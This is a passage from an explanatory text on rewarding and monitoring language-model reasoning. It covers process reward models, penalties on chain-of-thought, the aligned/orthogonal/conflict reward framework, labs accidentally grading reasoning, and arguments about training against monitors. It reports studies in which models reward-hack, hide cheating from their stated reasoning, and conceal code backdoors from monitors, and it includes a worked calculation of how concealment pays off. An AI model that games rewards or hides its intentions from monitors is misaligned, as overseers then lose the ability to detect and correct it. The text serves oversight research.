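Callaway and colleagues could give this feedback because the game turned part of each person's planning into mouse clicks. Formally, the tutor responded to behaviour, as a scorer of written reasoning does. The participants had no reason to mislead the tutor, since the planning it encouraged earned them more in the game. By contrast, a model that earns more reward by cheating has an incentive to mislead whoever scores its reasoning.

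### Scores for single steps

A *process reward model* gives the same kind of feedback to a language model. It is a second model, trained to score each step of a solution. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces a solution in which two mistakes cancel out as much as it reinforces a sound one. A process reward model can give the flawed solution a lower score, and it can also reward the good steps in a solution that ends with a wrong answer.

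If the designer combines the step scores by adding them up, the model learns to pad its reasoning. When each sound step earns 0.9, a five-step solution earns 4.5, and the same solution with five needless but sound steps added earns 9.

One remedy is to have the scorer estimate the chance that the solution will end correctly, and to reward each step by the change in that estimate. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, each of the two steps earns 0.2, and a needless step that leaves it at 0.9 earns nothing. The same method, potential-based shaping, solved the problem of the rat daydreaming about salt. The model can still gain by ending with a solution that only looks right to the scorer, unless the designer sets the estimate to zero once the model has answered.

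DeepSeek decided against using neural reward models to score either steps or answers in reasoning tasks. Its researchers had found that models trained at large scale learn to exploit such reward models, and retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing power. They did use neural reward models for general questions, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model's reasoning was by then solid enough to make this feasible.

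In *DeepSeek-R1*'s example of exploitation, a reward for helpfulness kept rising during training while the model's performance on programming contests fell. This is a reason to be cautious about learned scorers in general, but the helpfulness reward model scored only the final response, so the example doesn't show how a good process reward model would have performed.

### Penalties for stated intentions

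A designer can also penalise reasoning that announces misconduct. In *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether such a penalty would stop a model from cheating. The model worked on programming problems whose tests it could pass without writing a program that did what was asked. A second model read its reasoning, and training penalised the first model when the second detected cheating.

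The model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer made this obvious. Developers cannot easily tell when reasoning has become misleading, so Baker and colleagues advise them to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on it, even if this means giving up some performance.

The theft example shows how this can happen. Suppose the careful thief loses 3 points whenever it mentions the theft in its notes. Stealing then earns it $2 - 3 = -1$ if it mentions the theft and 2 if it doesn't, while honesty earns 1. If it mentions the theft in a fraction $m$ of the cases where it steals, stealing earns $2 - 3m$ on average, which is more than honesty earns once $m$ falls below one third.

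Suppose the agent initially steals half the time and mentions 90% of its thefts. Theft is then worth −0.7 on average. If separate parameters control the two choices through the logistic function, the gradient for stealing is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.7 - 1) = -0.425$, and the gradient for mentioning a theft is $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times (-1 - 2) = -0.135$. Training at first reduces theft faster than it reduces the share of thefts mentioned, as it did when a probe supplied the penalty. But if that share falls below one third before theft has disappeared, training starts to increase theft again.

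The penalty applies to writing about the theft, so the agent can stop writing about it and still steal. This is harder if the theft is so complicated that the agent has to write down a plan to carry it out. This fits the Frontier Model Forum's view that monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning. Monitoring does little against harms that a model can cause without much thought.

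Baker and colleagues let the monitor see the model's reasoning but not its actions, such as its edits to the code, because they wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone. This may have made honesty harder to learn. Josh Levy argued in a comment, discussed in the post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026), that it made hiding the intention the easiest solution. If the monitor had also seen the code, solving the problem properly might have been easier for the model than hiding the cheating in both the reasoning and the code. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that showing the monitor everything would be more natural.

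### When the two rewards conflict

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether rewards on reasoning make it misleading. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, including Rohin Shah, offer an explanation in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*. Their full paper is *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*.

They start from the observation that current models tend to write down all the critical steps when they solve hard problems. They then split the reward into a part that depends only on the reasoning text and a part that depends only on the output:

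$$R = R_{\text{text}}(z) + R_{\text{output}}(y)$$

The first part influences which words the model writes. The second influences the computation, because the model has to do the work that produces a good output. Kaufmann and colleagues sort pairs of rewards by whether one text can satisfy the first part and also describe the computation that the second part requires:

- The rewards are *in conflict* if no text can do both. A model that earns most by cheating on tests, and loses reward for writing about cheating, can't get the highest total with an accurate account of what it does.
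- They are *orthogonal*, or independent, if some text can do both. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- They are *aligned* if writing a high-scoring text makes the model do computations that improve its output. A reward for logically sound steps can work like this.

They predicted that conflicting rewards would make reasoning harder to monitor, orthogonal rewards would make no difference, and aligned rewards would make it easier. They tested this on two tasks. In one, a model inserted a backdoor into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to track a series of coin flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin.

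Monitoring collapsed in both tasks under conflicting rewards but still worked well under orthogonal and aligned ones. In the coin task, one conflicting reward was a length penalty, and the model shortened its reasoning so much that a reader could no longer be sure what it was about. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, which may explain why models in some earlier experiments kept their reasoning transparent even though they could have earned more reward by hiding something.

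The results support the first two predictions better than the third. Kaufmann and colleagues report that monitoring stayed effective with aligned rewards, but they don't say that it improved. They also designed both tasks, so they knew which computations would earn a high output reward. A company training a model on thousands of tasks may not know where cheating earns a high reward, so it may not know which of its rewards conflict.

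Whether a reward on reasoning conflicts with the output reward also depends on the task. In the shop, the penalty on theft notes creates a conflict if somebody is watching only half the time, because the most profitable plan involves theft. If somebody were always watching, no plan would earn more than the honest one, so the agent could describe its best plan accurately without mentioning theft, and the conflict would disappear. A designer might therefore make a penalty on reasoning safer by first removing opportunities to profit from cheating, though there would then be less need for the penalty.

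By this standard, DeepSeek's language reward looks orthogonal, since a model can describe almost any computation in one language. A mild length penalty may also be orthogonal, but may become conflicting when it makes the reasoning too short to include the steps the task requires.

### What the laboratories do

OpenAI's policy is to avoid directly grading the chain of thought when training reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, this is because a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might learn to leave out incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves.

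OpenAI has not always kept to this policy. A new automated system showed that graders had access to the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two smaller ones. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would eventually damage monitorability, and it has kept the policy.

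Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of this evidence. The result is reassuring about these runs, but it doesn't contradict Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for revealing a way to cheat that earned reward. An accidental grader may have scored something unrelated to cheating and had little effect on the total reward.

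Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing, and another had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. Opus 4's chains of thought were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided how important it was to avoid this. Redwood Research argues that the company should have changed its development process after the first technical error.

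For general questions, DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward on only the final summary, partly to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It based its safety reward on both the reasoning and the summary, to catch harmful content in either. By Kaufmann and colleagues' criteria, rewarding the reasoning is the riskier choice, but only if harmful reasoning would have helped the model earn reward elsewhere.

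The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers not train reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. It also asks them to develop standard tests of monitorability and publish the results. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning at the largest scales then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much.

Developers who don't grade reasoning during reinforcement learning can still train it in other ways. In OpenAI's *deliberative alignment*, a model first learns by supervised training on examples that reason about safety rules before answering. In the original version, the judge used in the later reinforcement learning didn't have access to the reasoning. The model got no reward for well-behaved reasoning at that stage, but it had already learned to imitate such reasoning from the examples.

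### Whether to train against a monitor

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for allowing more training on reasoning. Like the July review of training against probes, it starts from the premise that developers already train on imperfect measures and should keep some for testing. Its author adds that such training has had good results so far.

The author also hopes that several different monitors would be harder to fool together than separately. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code from monitors. When they trained it against only a monitor of the finished code, or only a monitor that also read the reasoning, the model learned to use its reasoning to get past that monitor. When they trained it against both, reasoning no longer helped it succeed without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This is encouraging, though the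 experiment tested only one older model and one kind of misconduct.

A developer can also respond to a monitor's warning by closing the loophole in the task or discarding the example instead of applying a penalty. The author proposes to have a language model describe the misconduct in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train the model to follow that principle. He expects this to produce less hidden misconduct than a penalty would, but offers no experiment comparing the two.

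Byrnes doubts that continued training of this sort would keep a model well behaved if the model also kept learning from its own experience. He expects powerful training with a fixed judge to teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training to let the model drift until small corrections can't bring it back. The author thinks drift and correction could balance out, especially with a varied set of measures. Neither has evidence from a model that learned this way for long.

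Mowshowitz objects that using a monitor in training makes it a worse test afterwards. This objection is especially strong for written reasoning, because people can read the reasoning and current models need it for long plans. The author is therefore more willing to train against careless work and cheating on tests than against scheming. He thinks a developer that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it.

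Matt MacDermott, whose argument the post summarises, illustrates the difference between training and testing with a calculation. Suppose that 90 percent of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its designers didn't intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones, and is easy to get around if training pushes against it. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, the model learns to get around it, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, the chance that a model which passes is aligned is

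$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Half of the models that pass are still misaligned. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, 90 percent of the models that passed both would be aligned.
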